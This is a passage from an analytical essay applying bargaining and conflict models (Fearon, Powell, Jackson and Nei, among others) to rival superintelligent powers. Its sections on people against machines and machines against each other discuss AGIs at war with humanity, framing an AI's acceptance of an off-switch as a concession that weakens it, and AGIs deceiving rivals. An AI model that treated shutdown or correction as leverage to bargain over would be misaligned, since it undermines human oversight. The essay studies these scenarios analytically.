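In a later paper, *Intervention and Peace*, Levine and Modica (2016) assume that outsiders deliberately help whichever side is losing once its land falls to a certain level. The result depends on when the help arrives.

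In a simple example, two societies divide 13 units of land between them, and each unit gives its holder one unit of power. A society cannot lose land while it has at least twice its rival's power. Outsiders with a power of 20 join the weaker society when its land falls to a set number of units.

| Outsiders step in at | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | The help comes too late, since 21 against 12 is not enough for safety, and the stronger side conquers everything |
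| 2 or 3 units | The weaker side holds out but can't advance, because its rival is safe again as soon as the outsiders withdraw |
| 4 or 5 units | The weaker side recovers enough to counter-attack, and the front swings back and forth until outsiders rescue the other side |
| 6 units | The outsiders defend a line in the middle, and only one unit ever changes hands |

Levine and Modica call the result in the second and fourth rows "hot peace". The term covers border skirmishes as well as two armies facing each other across a neutral zone, as in the Cold War. The third row is prolonged war, so moderate intervention is the bloodiest kind. It keeps both sides strong enough to attack. They class Syria's civil war as a prolonged war and put its deaths at about 380 per 100,000 people a year. They class Sri Lanka's as a hot peace and put its deaths at about 20, not far above the murder rate in the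 Americas. But a hot peace can last a long time. Over 26 years, Sri Lanka lost about 520 people per 100,000, twice the toll of the single year of fighting that followed the partition of India.

If the outsiders are strong enough and ready to help either side, a balance of power is stochastically stable and hegemony is not. This is the first of these models in which outside help makes a lasting near-peace between independent powers the normal condition. The outsiders don't need to be stronger than the whole region, as they are in my example, where they might look like its rulers. With a power of 10, they could not defeat a united region with 13, but they could hold the line in the middle if they stepped in at 6 units.

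### Who starts the wars

Levine and Modica concentrate on who wins. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto (2024), in *Conflict initiation function shapes the evolution of persistent outcomes in group conflict*, add the question of who attacks. In each period of their model, chance brings two groups together, and one of them may start a war, with a small probability that depends on what each group has. The war may then move resources from one group to the other. They prove three results about the long run, as wars become very rare:

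- If every group is equally likely to start a war, whatever its resources, all distributions of resources persist.
- If stronger groups are more likely to attack weaker ones, only hegemony persists.
- If weaker groups are more likely to attack stronger ones, only an equal division persists.

Surprisingly, the formula for winning does not affect these results. Bilancini and colleagues assume that any attacker has some fixed chance of winning at least one unit, even a group that holds nothing and rebels against a hegemon. As wars become rarer, differences in how often they start grow without limit, while differences in the odds of winning stay the same and eventually become negligible by comparison.

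Suppose, for example, that two groups have one unit of land each. In each period there is a 1 per cent chance of war between them, and if one has conquered the other, a 0.01 per cent chance that the loser rebels. If half of all wars and half of all rebellions change the division of land, the world spends 99 per cent of its time in hegemony. If a war between equals changes the division only one time in a hundred, the figure falls to 67 per cent. If wars then become a hundred times rarer and rebellions ten thousand times rarer, it rises to 99.5 per cent, even with the less decisive wars. In the limit it is 100 per cent under either formula, and the formula affects only how soon the first hegemony appears. At the original frequency of war, that takes 200 periods on average with the more decisive wars and 10,000 with the less decisive ones.

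The limit may be a poor guide to any real period, because the odds of winning still matter at realistic frequencies of war, as the drop from 99 to 67 per cent shows. The proof also depends on its assumption about victory. It fails under the exact ratio formula, which gives a group with no resources no chance of winning. An AI would be in that position if its conqueror deleted every copy, since it could not rebel.

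The conquest game helps explain which side would start the wars. With only two powers, a war benefits the richer one when m is above 1 and the poorer one when m is below 1. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that the weak may also attack because they have little to lose, and the strong because victory looks easy or they feel entitled to expand. An outside power may also embolden a weak state just by seeming likely to help it.

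### Three candidates for a lasting peace

These models offer three possible counterexamples to the two-outcome view, and the table compares them with the six conditions.

| Condition | Costly war in the conquest game | Hot peace with strong outsiders | Equal division when the weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers survive an attack | No, a loser disappears | Yes, with outside help | Yes, even a group with nothing can win land back |
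| No common authority | Yes | Yes, if the outsiders do not govern | Yes |
| No gain from striking first | Yes, if losses are high enough | Gains are small and temporary | Unknown, since wars start at random |
| Survives growth, entrants and mistakes | Only if holdings stay within limits | Survives bad luck, but not the loss of the outsiders | Returns after shocks, with a fixed number of groups |
| Lasts | For ever, if nothing changes | Most of the time | Most of the time |
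| Not simply assumed | Peace follows from assumed losses | The outsiders' safety and policy are assumed | Who attacks is assumed |

The case of costly war comes closest to a full counterexample. Rulers there keep the peace because of their own calculations, without anyone enforcing it. But a single invention could end this peace, as it could end Hirshleifer's anarchy, and the peace would not recover. The other two candidates recover from shocks, but through fighting. If wars are very rare, an equal division could last for ages between them, and it would be odd to call that perpetual war.

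These models show that the two-outcome view doesn't follow just from conquerors growing stronger with each victory. Winners must also continue to lose little in war, and outsiders must be unable to help the loser. The models don't show that such a peace is likely after the singularity.

### Outsiders to a system that covers the Earth

A contest that covers the whole planet may leave no outsiders, and without them a hegemon is almost invulnerable in Levine and Modica's formula. If the outsiders' power in the earlier example falls from 20 to 1, the hegemon's ratio rises from 6 to 101, and its chance of losing land becomes 10^194 times smaller than the ordinary chance. That number reflects the shape of the formula more than anything we know about rebellions. The formula also leaves out Palladium's argument that a ruler without enemies loses the threat that kept its factions together. Still,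 it is clear enough that a world hegemon would be safer than the Chinese emperors were.

Levine and Modica thought in 2013 that a world hegemony was unlikely, because the oceans still protected the United States and China from each other. They hoped that America would prevent hegemony in Eurasia, with its five large rivals, as England once did in Europe. But oceans don't stop attacks on software, and they may do little to stop other weapons that a superintelligence could design. A settlement on Mars would be better protected, but it would have to grow large before it could prevent hegemony on Earth. Levine and Modica argue that Mongolia was too small to prevent hegemony in China, and a young colony would be much smaller relative to Earth than Mongolia was relative to China.

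Each power could also keep a reserve that its rivals can't reach, such as submarines or buried data centres. In the formula, A is the power that a society can still call on after losing all its land, so two equal hidden reserves would have the same effect as outsiders. With T at 4, each reserve would need a third of a hegemon's power to stop hegemony from lasting, and even then the two sides might go on fighting over land forever.

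A smaller reserve is enough if it can destroy resources. In the example with a 60–40 split and m = 2, the poorer power can deter the richer one if its reserve could destroy 13.3 per cent of their combined resources after a defeat. This works only if the richer power cannot find the reserve first and believes that its rival would still use it with nothing left to save.

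## Commitment problems between powers that plan far ahead

A ruler in the conquest game can attack a neighbour or leave it alone, but he can't offer it a deal. Real powers can, which makes war hard to explain. If two powers can foresee roughly how a war would go, they could divide the prize to match the expected result and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them. Some writers on AI think two superintelligences would agree on the odds and make such a deal. If so, the two-outcome view is easy to refute. But a deal also has to hold afterwards, which can be harder for powers that plan far ahead than for short-sighted ones.

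### The range of possible deals

Suppose that powers A and B dispute a prize. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A and B the amounts a and b, measured as shares of the prize. A then expects p − a from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − b. If neither likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace to war whenever A's share of the prize lies between

p − a and p + b

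If A and B are equally likely to win a war, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting, war is worth 40 per cent of the prize to each side. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 per cent. If A's chance of winning is 90 per cent, the range moves to between 80 and 100 per cent. B would then get at most 20 per cent, but fighting would be worth nothing to it.

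The range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from war. If two equal powers would each lose only 1 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, they have to settle on a share between 49 and 51 per cent, which leaves little room for error.

### Why a deal can fail

Fearon names three obstacles: private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, indivisible stakes, and the inability to commit to a deal.

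Private information matters because both sides can be optimistic at once. Suppose they are fighting over something worth 100, each would lose 10 by going to war, and each thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects 55 from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both of them 55. Sharing information would help, but a power that admits weakness gets a worse deal, so the other side has little reason to believe what it says about its own strength.

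In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and explaining its plan of attack would have ruined the plan. Superintelligent powers that fight through software might face a worse version of this problem. A power can prove that it can break into a rival's computers by revealing the flaw it would use, but the rival will then fix the flaw.

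However, ignorance is a poor explanation for a war that never ends, because fighting reveals each side's strength. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) cites a later observation by Fearon that after a few years both sides in a civil war usually know each other's abilities and resolve. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Wars between states tend to be shorter, averaging about 15 months for 78 wars between 1816 and 1985. Powell also points to Britain, which became more certain about Hitler, concluded that it was unwilling to give him what he wanted, and went to war in 1939.

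Some stakes can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon thought that this rarely ruled out a compromise, since the parties can pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell goes further and counts indivisibility as a commitment problem. If a power has a 60 per cent chance of winning an indivisible prize by war, a lottery can give it the same chance without the destruction, but the loser of the lottery can still go to war.

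### The declining power's choice

The commitment problem is most serious when power is shifting. Suppose a strong power knows it is about to weaken, perhaps because a rival is building better AI. The rival would like to avoid war by promising to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. So the declining power has to compare a war now with the best peace it can count on.

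Let the prize yield the same income in every period for ever, and measure each outcome as an average share of that income. Four quantities decide the matter:

- p is the declining power's chance of winning a war now.
- p′ is its chance from the next period onwards.
- c is what a war costs it, as a share of the prize.
- δ, the discount factor, is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. A patient power has a δ close to 1.

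The winner of a war keeps the whole prize, so a war now is worth p − c. If the declining power waits, its rival can give it at most the entire income of the present period, which makes up a fraction 1 − δ of the value of the whole future. After that, the rival gives it only just enough to prevent a war, p′ − c, and the later periods make up the remaining δ. The declining power therefore fights if

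p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ − c)

This is Fearon's condition, rewritten from the declining power's side. For a power with a 70 per cent chance of winning now and a war cost of 10 per cent, war is worth 0.6. If its chance is about to fall to 30 per cent and δ is 0.9, waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so it attacks. If δ is only 0.4, waiting is worth up to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it accepts the rival's bribe. If δ is 0.9 but its chance falls only to 68 per cent, waiting is worth up to 0.622, and peace holds. But a more patient power, with a δ of 0.99, would attack even over that small decline, because waiting would be worth at most 0.584.

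Neither side in this model misunderstands the other or wants to fight. Fearon stresses that the declining power attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause the war by itself.

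A slower shift is much less dangerous. If the same fall from 70 to 30 per cent takes 20 periods, at two points a period, with δ at 0.9, the rising power can keep the peace by giving its rival a share of the income each period. This share is 78 per cent in the first period, falls gradually to 40 per cent in the last period of the decline, and is 20 per cent from then on.

A faster shift in power has the same effect as greater patience, because both shrink the part of the future in which the rising power is still weak enough to have to make concessions. Suppose a power values next year at 90 per cent of this year. If its chance of winning falls from 70 to 69.5 per cent over a year, it stays at peace. If the same fall takes a month, δ for that month is about 0.991, and the formula predicts war.

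### Who gains from the peace

It is hard to believe that such a small shift in power would cause a war. The result depends on the assumption that the rising power makes every offer and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell instead has the declining power make the offers, so it keeps the savings and receives p′ + c in later periods. The table shows how far the declining power's chance of winning can fall from 70 per cent in a single period without causing a war, if war costs each side 10 per cent.

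| δ | Rising power sets the terms | Declining power sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60 points | Any fall |
| 0.9 | 4.4 points | 24.4 points |
| 0.99 | 0.4 points | 20.4 points |

As δ approaches 1, the first figure approaches zero, while the second approaches 20 points, the two sides' combined losses from the war, or 10 if they split the savings evenly. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power during one period is larger than the surplus that peace creates. Very patient powers can therefore stay at peace through moderate shifts, but only if the rising power leaves its rival a share of what peace saves.

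Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that large and rapid economic shifts between states are exceedingly rare. This is less reassuring for a world with superintelligence. In Forethought's example, one bloc's share of world output rises from 60 to 86 per cent in nine years, with most of the change at the end. The motive to go to war to forestall a decline is strongest during the years of rapid growth, and it should disappear once both powers reach the limits of technology, because neither will then be facing one.

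### Bargaining over strength itself

A rising power might avoid an attack by giving up some of what makes it strong. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too. An AI developer could similarly share its models or hand over chips, if the other side could check that it wasn't holding any back.

Concessions of this kind are risky when the recipient can use them to demand more. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they didn't trust him to stop there, and a destructive war followed. Yet in a later model by Fearon, which Powell analyses, the powers never fight if each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. One side keeps demanding a little more, and the other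 keeps giving in because no single demand is worth a war.

This kind of peace can still eliminate one of the powers. Suppose that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, that the weaker side's losses from fighting equal 10 per cent of the value of the prize, and that δ is 0.9. If two powers start with half the territory each and only one makes demands, it can take one more percentage point every period. After 40 periods it has 90 per cent. War is then worth nothing to the other power, so the first can demand the rest and become a singleton through negotiation alone.

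Fighting returns if one concession abruptly changes the odds of winning a war, as losing a mountain pass might. If the side that makes the demands also keeps the savings from peace, any jump in the odds causes war between sufficiently patient powers. If the side that concedes keeps the savings, Powell finds that war requires a jump of at least d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. This is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the prize. Control over a rival's AI, or permission to make an irreversible breakthrough, might well shift the odds that much.

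### Patience when a rival can disappear

Game theorists usually expect patience to help cooperation. Suppose that two powers each earn 50 a period by keeping a deal. A power that cheats earns 80 once and then 30 a period, because the other side retaliates. If δ is the weight a power gives the next period relative to the current one, cheating is worth a discounted average of 80(1 − δ) + 30δ a period. This is less than 50 when δ is above 0.6, so sufficiently patient powers keep the deal.

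The result changes when an attack can eliminate the other side. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A long future doesn't help, because a strategy such as tit for tat, which answers each betrayal with another, works only if the victim survives.

Suppose an attacker gives up one period's income to prepare a surprise attack, and then has a 60 per cent chance of earning 100 a period for ever and a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. The attack is worth 60δ, which exceeds the 50 from peace if δ is above 0.83. The immediate loss of income therefore deters a short-sighted power but not a patient one.

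Patience doesn't make every war attractive, though. At even odds the attack is worth only 50δ, which is always less than peace. An attack is also worse than peace if the war permanently destroys a fifth of the prize, since it is then worth 48δ. Powell notes that war in Fearon's model causes a one-time loss, which becomes negligible compared with an endless future, whereas a permanent loss of part of the prize never does. Much therefore depends on whether superintelligent powers could repair the damage. If they could rebuild their factories within a year, the risk of losing them would do little to deter a patient attacker. Permanent loss of energy or knowledge would deter it more, as would a hidden reserve that let the victim survive and retaliate.

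The advantage of striking first can end a peace between equals by leaving no deal that both sides prefer to attacking. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of what is at stake by fighting. If surprise raises the attacker's chance of winning to 55 per cent, any split that gives each side between 45 and 55 per cent is safe, but if it raises that chance to 65 per cent, no split is safe. Fearon doubts that this advantage alone often causes wars. European leaders held extreme views about it in July 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it usually narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

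### When peace costs more than war

Fearon's model includes the losses from fighting but not the expense of staying armed. In practice deterrence is expensive, and powers in an armed peace must spend on it in every period. Powell shows that a patient power may then prefer a war that would end the expense. If the powers are very patient, at least one of them wants to attack when a war would destroy a smaller fraction of resources than they together spend on arms. War is more tempting still if the attacker gains an advantage by rearming before it strikes.

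This threatens peace in Hirshleifer's anarchy, if fighting effort there is what the powers must devote to an armed peace. When decisiveness is 0.5, two equal powers keep only 33.3 of their 50 units each, and an all-out war at even odds looks attractive. Suppose the war permanently destroys 20 of the 100 units. The winner would have 80 and no rival to arm against, so each side expects 40 units a period from war, compared with 33.3 from peace. Only a permanent loss of more than a third would keep them at peace. When decisiveness is 0.2 and arms use few resources, a loss of more than 11 per cent is enough, but when decisiveness is 0.9, the loss would have to be more than 82 per cent.

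President Eisenhower considered such a war in 1953. In a letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, he worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He asked whether duty to future generations might require the United States to begin a war at the best moment. A patient power reasons this way, though the United States never acted on it. *The Causes of War*, an outline for a university lecture, lists "costs of peace", such as the cost of deterrence, as a fourth cause of war between rational powers, alongside Fearon's three.

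Disarmament would leave both sides better off than war or an armed peace, giving them 50 each in the example. But each would have to trust the other not to rearm in secret, so trying to avoid the cost of an armed peace brings back the commitment problem.

A government can also prefer war when its country would do better to settle. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power may start a war because victory would help it stay there. Suppose that rulers receive 90 per cent of their country's resources while in power and 10 per cent after losing it. They have an even chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after winning a war. Each side is equally likely to win the war, which would destroy a tenth of a prize of 100. The other country therefore expects 45 from fighting and will concede at most 55 to avoid it. That settlement is worth 27.5 to the rulers and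 war is worth 36.9, so they choose war, although their country can expect only 45 from it.

### How long such a war would last

All of these calculations hold even if the war ends. Fearon treats war as a single lottery whose winner takes everything permanently, so a preventive war between the last two powers would produce a singleton.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused the war. They model war as a series of battles with chances to settle along the way, and find that the desirability of peace itself creates a commitment problem, so a war can continue past the first opportunity to end it. A war would last forever only if a commitment problem survived every battle and neither side could ever win. A single period of rapid growth in AI could start a war, but it doesn't give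 either side a reason to keep fighting after that growth has stopped.

### People against machines

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AGIs with different goals. He also co-developed the Lag-Attack-Defence model, but here he assumes that the AIs have roughly human-level power, so neither side can simply crush the other. He expects peace to be harder between people and AIs than between human states, for three reasons.

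Humans and AIs may disagree about who would win a war between them. AI test scores don't translate into odds of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind, and an AI may behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. People may also be overconfident. Someone who thinks AIs will always be docile tools will put humanity's chance of winning at 100 per cent and see no reason to negotiate.

Power may also shift quickly, as developers use more data and computing power, models suddenly gain new abilities and AIs improve other AIs. The obvious subjects for negotiation make this worse, because an AI becomes stronger if people let it improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. Like the Finnish islands, these concessions change what each side can demand next.

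Goldstein still worries that a war would escalate because the two sides lack "focal points", the economist Thomas Schelling's term for solutions that everyone expects everyone else to choose. Enemies have often stopped at coastlines or refrained from using gas because such limits were obvious to both. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory that we could spare in return for their sparing ours, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

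To address these causes, he proposes better measurement of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, and more trade with them, supported by property rights. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, and a part in democratic government. A territory would give both sides a border to respect and the AIs something to lose. A limit on improvement is harder to negotiate, because the AIs would have to give up future strength in return for a promise.

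Readers of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* questioned its assumptions. One doubted that all people would side against all AIs. Goldstein answered that his argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Another reader doubted that "human level" covers a wide range of abilities. If the range is narrow, AIs may pass through it so quickly that the paper's model rarely applies. A third thought that a dangerous AI might be more like a hurricane than a rival that people could negotiate with.

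The objection about human-level ability is much weaker against a model of several AI powers. Two superintelligences could be evenly matched long after both had surpassed people. They might also have more focal points, since each would have data centres and energy supplies that the other could threaten or spare. Rapid shifts in power would be as dangerous between them as between people and AIs.

### Machines against each other

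In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue that great capability may not be enough to prevent costly conflict, which they define as conflict where all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome. AGIs might be better than people at making credible promises and revealing private information, for instance by letting rivals inspect their code. But adopting the methods that would make this possible may be risky in the early contest between AGIs, and some promises and disclosures may be too hard to compute. One reader asked how an AGI would know it had received a true copy of a rival's code. Clifton and colleagues replied that AGIs might solve this problem, but might equally find new ways to deceive each other. In a related paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton model agents that can disclose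 private information conditionally.

Even perfectly reliable promises and full disclosure would not prevent every war. Two AGIs might each be willing to accept 40 percent of what is in dispute rather than fight. But if both bind themselves to demand 60 percent before hearing from the other, neither can back down, and their ability to commit causes a war. Some agents might also want conflict. If each gains more from hurting the other than it loses by fighting, war benefits the two overall, and no deal would be acceptable to both.

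Clifton and colleagues add that a conflict can be terrible for people without harming the AGIs much. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war depends only on what the fighters expect to lose. Two evenly matched AGIs with backups elsewhere might expect to lose 1 per cent each in a war that killed every human being. Both would still prefer any split that gave each of them between 49 and 51 per cent to fighting, but a small disagreement about the odds would be enough to start the war.

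## Alliances, trade and the record of state systems

When only two powers exist, they can share what is in dispute or fight over it. With three or more, some can also make a deal at another's expense. Alliances may therefore protect weak powers or help stronger ones partition them.

### Three powers

Suppose three powers hold 40, 35 and 25 units of resources, allies add their strength together, and m is 2 in the ratio formula. If the two weaker powers attack the strongest, they have 60 units against 40 and win 69 per cent of the time. If they divide all 100 units in proportion to their strength after winning, the middle power expects 40.4 units from the war and the weakest 28.8. Both expect more than they have now, so they have a reason to join forces.

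After a victory, however, the allies face each other with 58 and 42 units. The larger would win a second war 66 per cent of the time, so it expects about 66 units from fighting and attacks its old ally. The table shows what the weakest power can expect if war ends with the first victory and if it doesn't.

| Choice of the weakest power | If the fighting then stops | If the survivors then fight |
|---|---|---|
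| Join the 35 against the 40 | 28.8 | 23.4 |
| Join the 40 against the 35 | 29.8 | 21.8 |
| Stay out while the others fight | 25 | 10 |

A short-sighted weak power would side with the strongest, but one that looks ahead would side with the middle power, because that is the smaller partner to face afterwards. It would most like to keep its 25 units in peace, but if the other two are going to fight anyway, staying out leaves it facing a winner with 75. It could ask for 45 of the 100 units in return for joining, which would raise its prospects to 27.8 even with a second war. But the middle power would have little reason to honour the deal once the strongest was gone.

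*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* finds a similar pattern in three historical systems: the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BCE, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century CE, and China again in the sixth. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. When one power declined abruptly, the other two had a strong incentive to be the first to prey on it. The article concludes that systems of three are more warlike than systems of two or many. Both Chinese cases ended in unification.

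An older theory describes how weak states can survive. In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call a system stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty. They distinguish this from resource stability, in which shares of wealth change only because some economies do better than others. In the basic version of the theory, the larger side always wins. Every state survives if each is "essential", meaning that some group holds more than half of all resources with it but not without it. If three states hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of resources, any two have a majority, so all three are essential. If four states hold 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent, the smallest never makes the difference between a majority and a minority, and the others can safely divide it.

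An essential state can protect itself by giving resources to the strongest power. If the powers with 40 and 35 units threaten the one with 25, it can give 10 to the power with 40, which leaves 50, 35 and 15. The strongest power then has exactly half and cannot win alone. Neither of the others will help it grow, because with more than half it could take everything. They also won't risk fighting each other, since that would give it an opening.

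All three powers survive without a ruler or a war, but the strongest is one unit short of a majority. The peace ends if it grows slightly faster than the others or if they have misjudged its strength. The full theory addresses these dangers by adding growth, preventive war, war costs and geography.

### Why military alliances keep shifting

Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, asked whether any pattern of alliances could keep the peace among many countries. In their model, a country can attack together with any of its allies, and the victim's remaining allies defend it. Attackers with a combined strength of A beat defenders with a combined strength of D if

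A > γD

where γ is above 1 when defence has the advantage. A country is vulnerable if some aggressor and its allies could defeat it. A network of alliances is war-stable if it meets three conditions:

- No country is vulnerable.
- No two countries could form a new alliance that would make another country vulnerable.
- Every alliance is needed, so that either partner would become vulnerable by dropping it. (Alliances cost something to maintain, and countries drop those that serve no purpose.)

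Jackson and Nei prove that with three or more countries, no network containing any alliance is war-stable. Suppose that Austria and Britain are allies. Austria must need the alliance, so some other country, say France, could conquer Austria with its own allies' help if Britain stayed out. France and Britain cannot already be allies, or they could conquer Austria now, but they can become allies. Whatever makes Britain useful to Austria also gives France a reason to bribe it. Britain then changes sides, which strengthens the attackers and weakens the defence, and Austria falls. The proof holds for any distribution of strength and any weapons technology.

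The one remaining exception is a world with no alliances, which is war-stable if every country can hold off any two others combined. For countries of equal strength, this requires γ to be at least 2. Jackson and Nei treat this as an extreme case, but it is important here because it is a peace among independent powers with no ruler. It is also harder to achieve than the formula implies, because in the model countries can add only one alliance at a time. If three could combine at once, each country would have to hold off three.

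The theorem shows that some country can always gain by changing an alliance. It does not establish how often wars occur, and it assumes that countries look only one step ahead. Under this assumption, Britain betrays Austria without considering whether France will attack Britain next. A power that does consider this may refuse to join, as the three-power example shows.

Whether alliance networks are stable also depends on who can fight together. Jackson and Nei find that if attackers must all be allied with one another, and all countries are equally strong, stable networks can exist when offence has the advantage and there are enough countries. Countries then need their alliances so badly that they keep many of them. But history seldom fits the rule that attackers must all be allied. Of 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 with at least three countries on one side, none had a fully allied group on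 both sides.

### How trade makes an alliance worth keeping

Jackson and Nei then add trade between allies to their model. Countries now keep alliances that they do not need for defence, so each has more potential defenders. A country that helps to conquer a trading partner also loses a customer and a supplier.

Suppose that all countries are alike and that each does best with d partners, because another partner would cost more than the extra trade is worth. Jackson and Nei find two ways such a world can be stable.

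In one, a country's partners have few partners in common with it. If no two countries share more than k allies, the network is stable whenever

γ ≥ (d + 1)/(d − k − 1)

If countries have ten partners each and no more than two in common, γ must be at least 1.57. This arrangement works however rich the spoils of war are, because a victim's partners are too scattered to combine against it. It would fail if the same ten countries were all allied with one another, since they could then turn on any member.

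In the other, trade is valuable enough that no country would attack a partner. Any arrangement of alliances is then stable if γ is at least (d + 1)/(d − 1), or 1.22 with ten partners (d = 10). Some defensive advantage is still needed, but trade makes the required level much lower than 2.

This second route is narrow because a country with many interchangeable trading partners loses little when it loses one. The spoils of a war must be worth no more than twice the net value of the last partner a country adds, since at least two attackers share them. Suppose that d partners bring a country benefits of 12√d and that each costs it 2 to maintain. The country does best with nine partners, for a net gain of 18. The ninth partner adds only 0.06 to that gain, so spoils of more than 0.12 would be enough to tempt an attacker.

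Jackson and Nei cite work by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig on the years 1950 to 2000, which found that two countries were less likely to have a military dispute if they traded more with each other, but more likely to go to war if one of them traded more with the rest of the world. Trade restrains a power most when that power depends on a partner it cannot replace.

### Powers that can make everything themselves

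If trade brings no benefit, the model with trade reduces to the model without it, and the impossibility result applies again. A superintelligent power that could produce everything it wanted might gain nothing from trade.

Two self-sufficient countries can both gain from trade if each specialises in what it produces relatively cheaply. Differences in relative costs come from skill, climate, natural resources and the scale of production. Powers that can quickly copy any skill would lose one of these reasons to trade, but a power with abundant sunlight could still sell energy to one with rare metals.

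The harder problem is that conquest might yield more than trade. Jackson and Nei note that a country is a less attractive target when its wealth lies in its people's abilities, which are hard to carry off. A conqueror with its own AI workers would not need those people. Suppose trade with a neighbour is worth 5 units a year, while the neighbour's land and energy could produce 40. If the conqueror could run them as well as the neighbour did, it would give up 5 to gain 40. With only 5 units of trade to lose, it could be tempted by even a small chance of victory, unless war brought other losses.

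Trade would restrain rival superintelligences only if each produced something the other could not copy or seize. A rival's future discoveries might qualify if two superintelligences researching independently would find things that a single larger one would miss, but nobody has shown that they would.

### The fall in war since 1950

Jackson and Nei compare their model with two centuries of data. Alliances have become more numerous, and they last longer:

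| | Before about 1950 | After about 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alliances per country | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 70% | 95% |

War has become rarer. There were on average 56 wars a year for every 100,000 pairs of countries between 1820 and 1959, and 5 between 1960 and 2000.

The elevenfold drop in wars per pair of states exaggerates the change. The number of states in the data rose from 75 in 1950 to 192 in 2003, so the number of pairs rose from 2,775 to 18,336, and many of the new pairs were too far apart to fight. Wars per country fell by about two-thirds, which is still a large decline. If lesser military disputes are included, the rate per pair fell only by half.

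Trade grew over the same period, from 7.1 per cent of world output in 1950 to 25.3 per cent in 2012, but the timing fits the theory poorly. Exports made up 11.9 per cent of world output in 1913, just before the First World War, and 11.7 per cent in 1973. Much of the decline in war therefore came before trade passed its 1913 level, which had not prevented a world war. Jackson and Nei accept that trade before 1914 was not yet enough. A defender of the theory could add that who trades with whom matters more than the total.

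Comparisons between countries support the theory only weakly. Among pairs of countries within 1,000 kilometres of each other between 1950 and 2000, those that traded more were much less likely to be at war. But when Jackson and Nei looked only at the outbreak of new wars, the result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the dependence between repeated observations of the same pair. Each additional trading partner was associated with about 8 per cent lower odds of being at war, but this borderline result disappeared when they compared each country with itself over time.

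Alliances and peace may also lead to trade. *Quantifying dynamical spillover in co-evolving multiplex networks* found that two states were considerably more likely to start trading after forming an alliance than they would be if the two events were unrelated. Peace encourages trade, and rising incomes or the spread of democracy may contribute to both. Jackson and Nei state that their figures do not prove causation.

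Nuclear weapons are the obvious rival explanation for peace. Jackson and Nei reply that they could make a world without trade stable only if all countries had them, and then there would be no alliances. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, yet they live in relative peace and have many allies. This is a good argument that nuclear weapons don't explain everything, but a weaker one that they didn't keep the peace between the countries that own them. The basic model assumes that victory is worth the losses, and nuclear war is the clearest case in which it would not be.

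### China, Rome and Europe

Earlier state systems provide evidence over longer periods. China's Warring States fought for more than two centuries until one of them, Qin, conquered its last rival in 221 BCE. Europe has had several great powers since the Middle Ages, and Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all failed to unite it.

The political scientist Victoria Hui compared the two systems in her 2005 book *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*. She rejects the idea that China was "destined to have authoritarian rule under a unified empire" and thinks Europe could have turned out differently. On her account, Qin won partly by dividing its opponents and partly through reforms that let it raise large armies from its own population. European rulers often relied on loans and mercenaries instead, which weakened their states and made conquest harder to sustain.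 If she is right, Europe escaped conquest by a single state partly because its would-be conquerors used worse methods, not only because of the balance of power.

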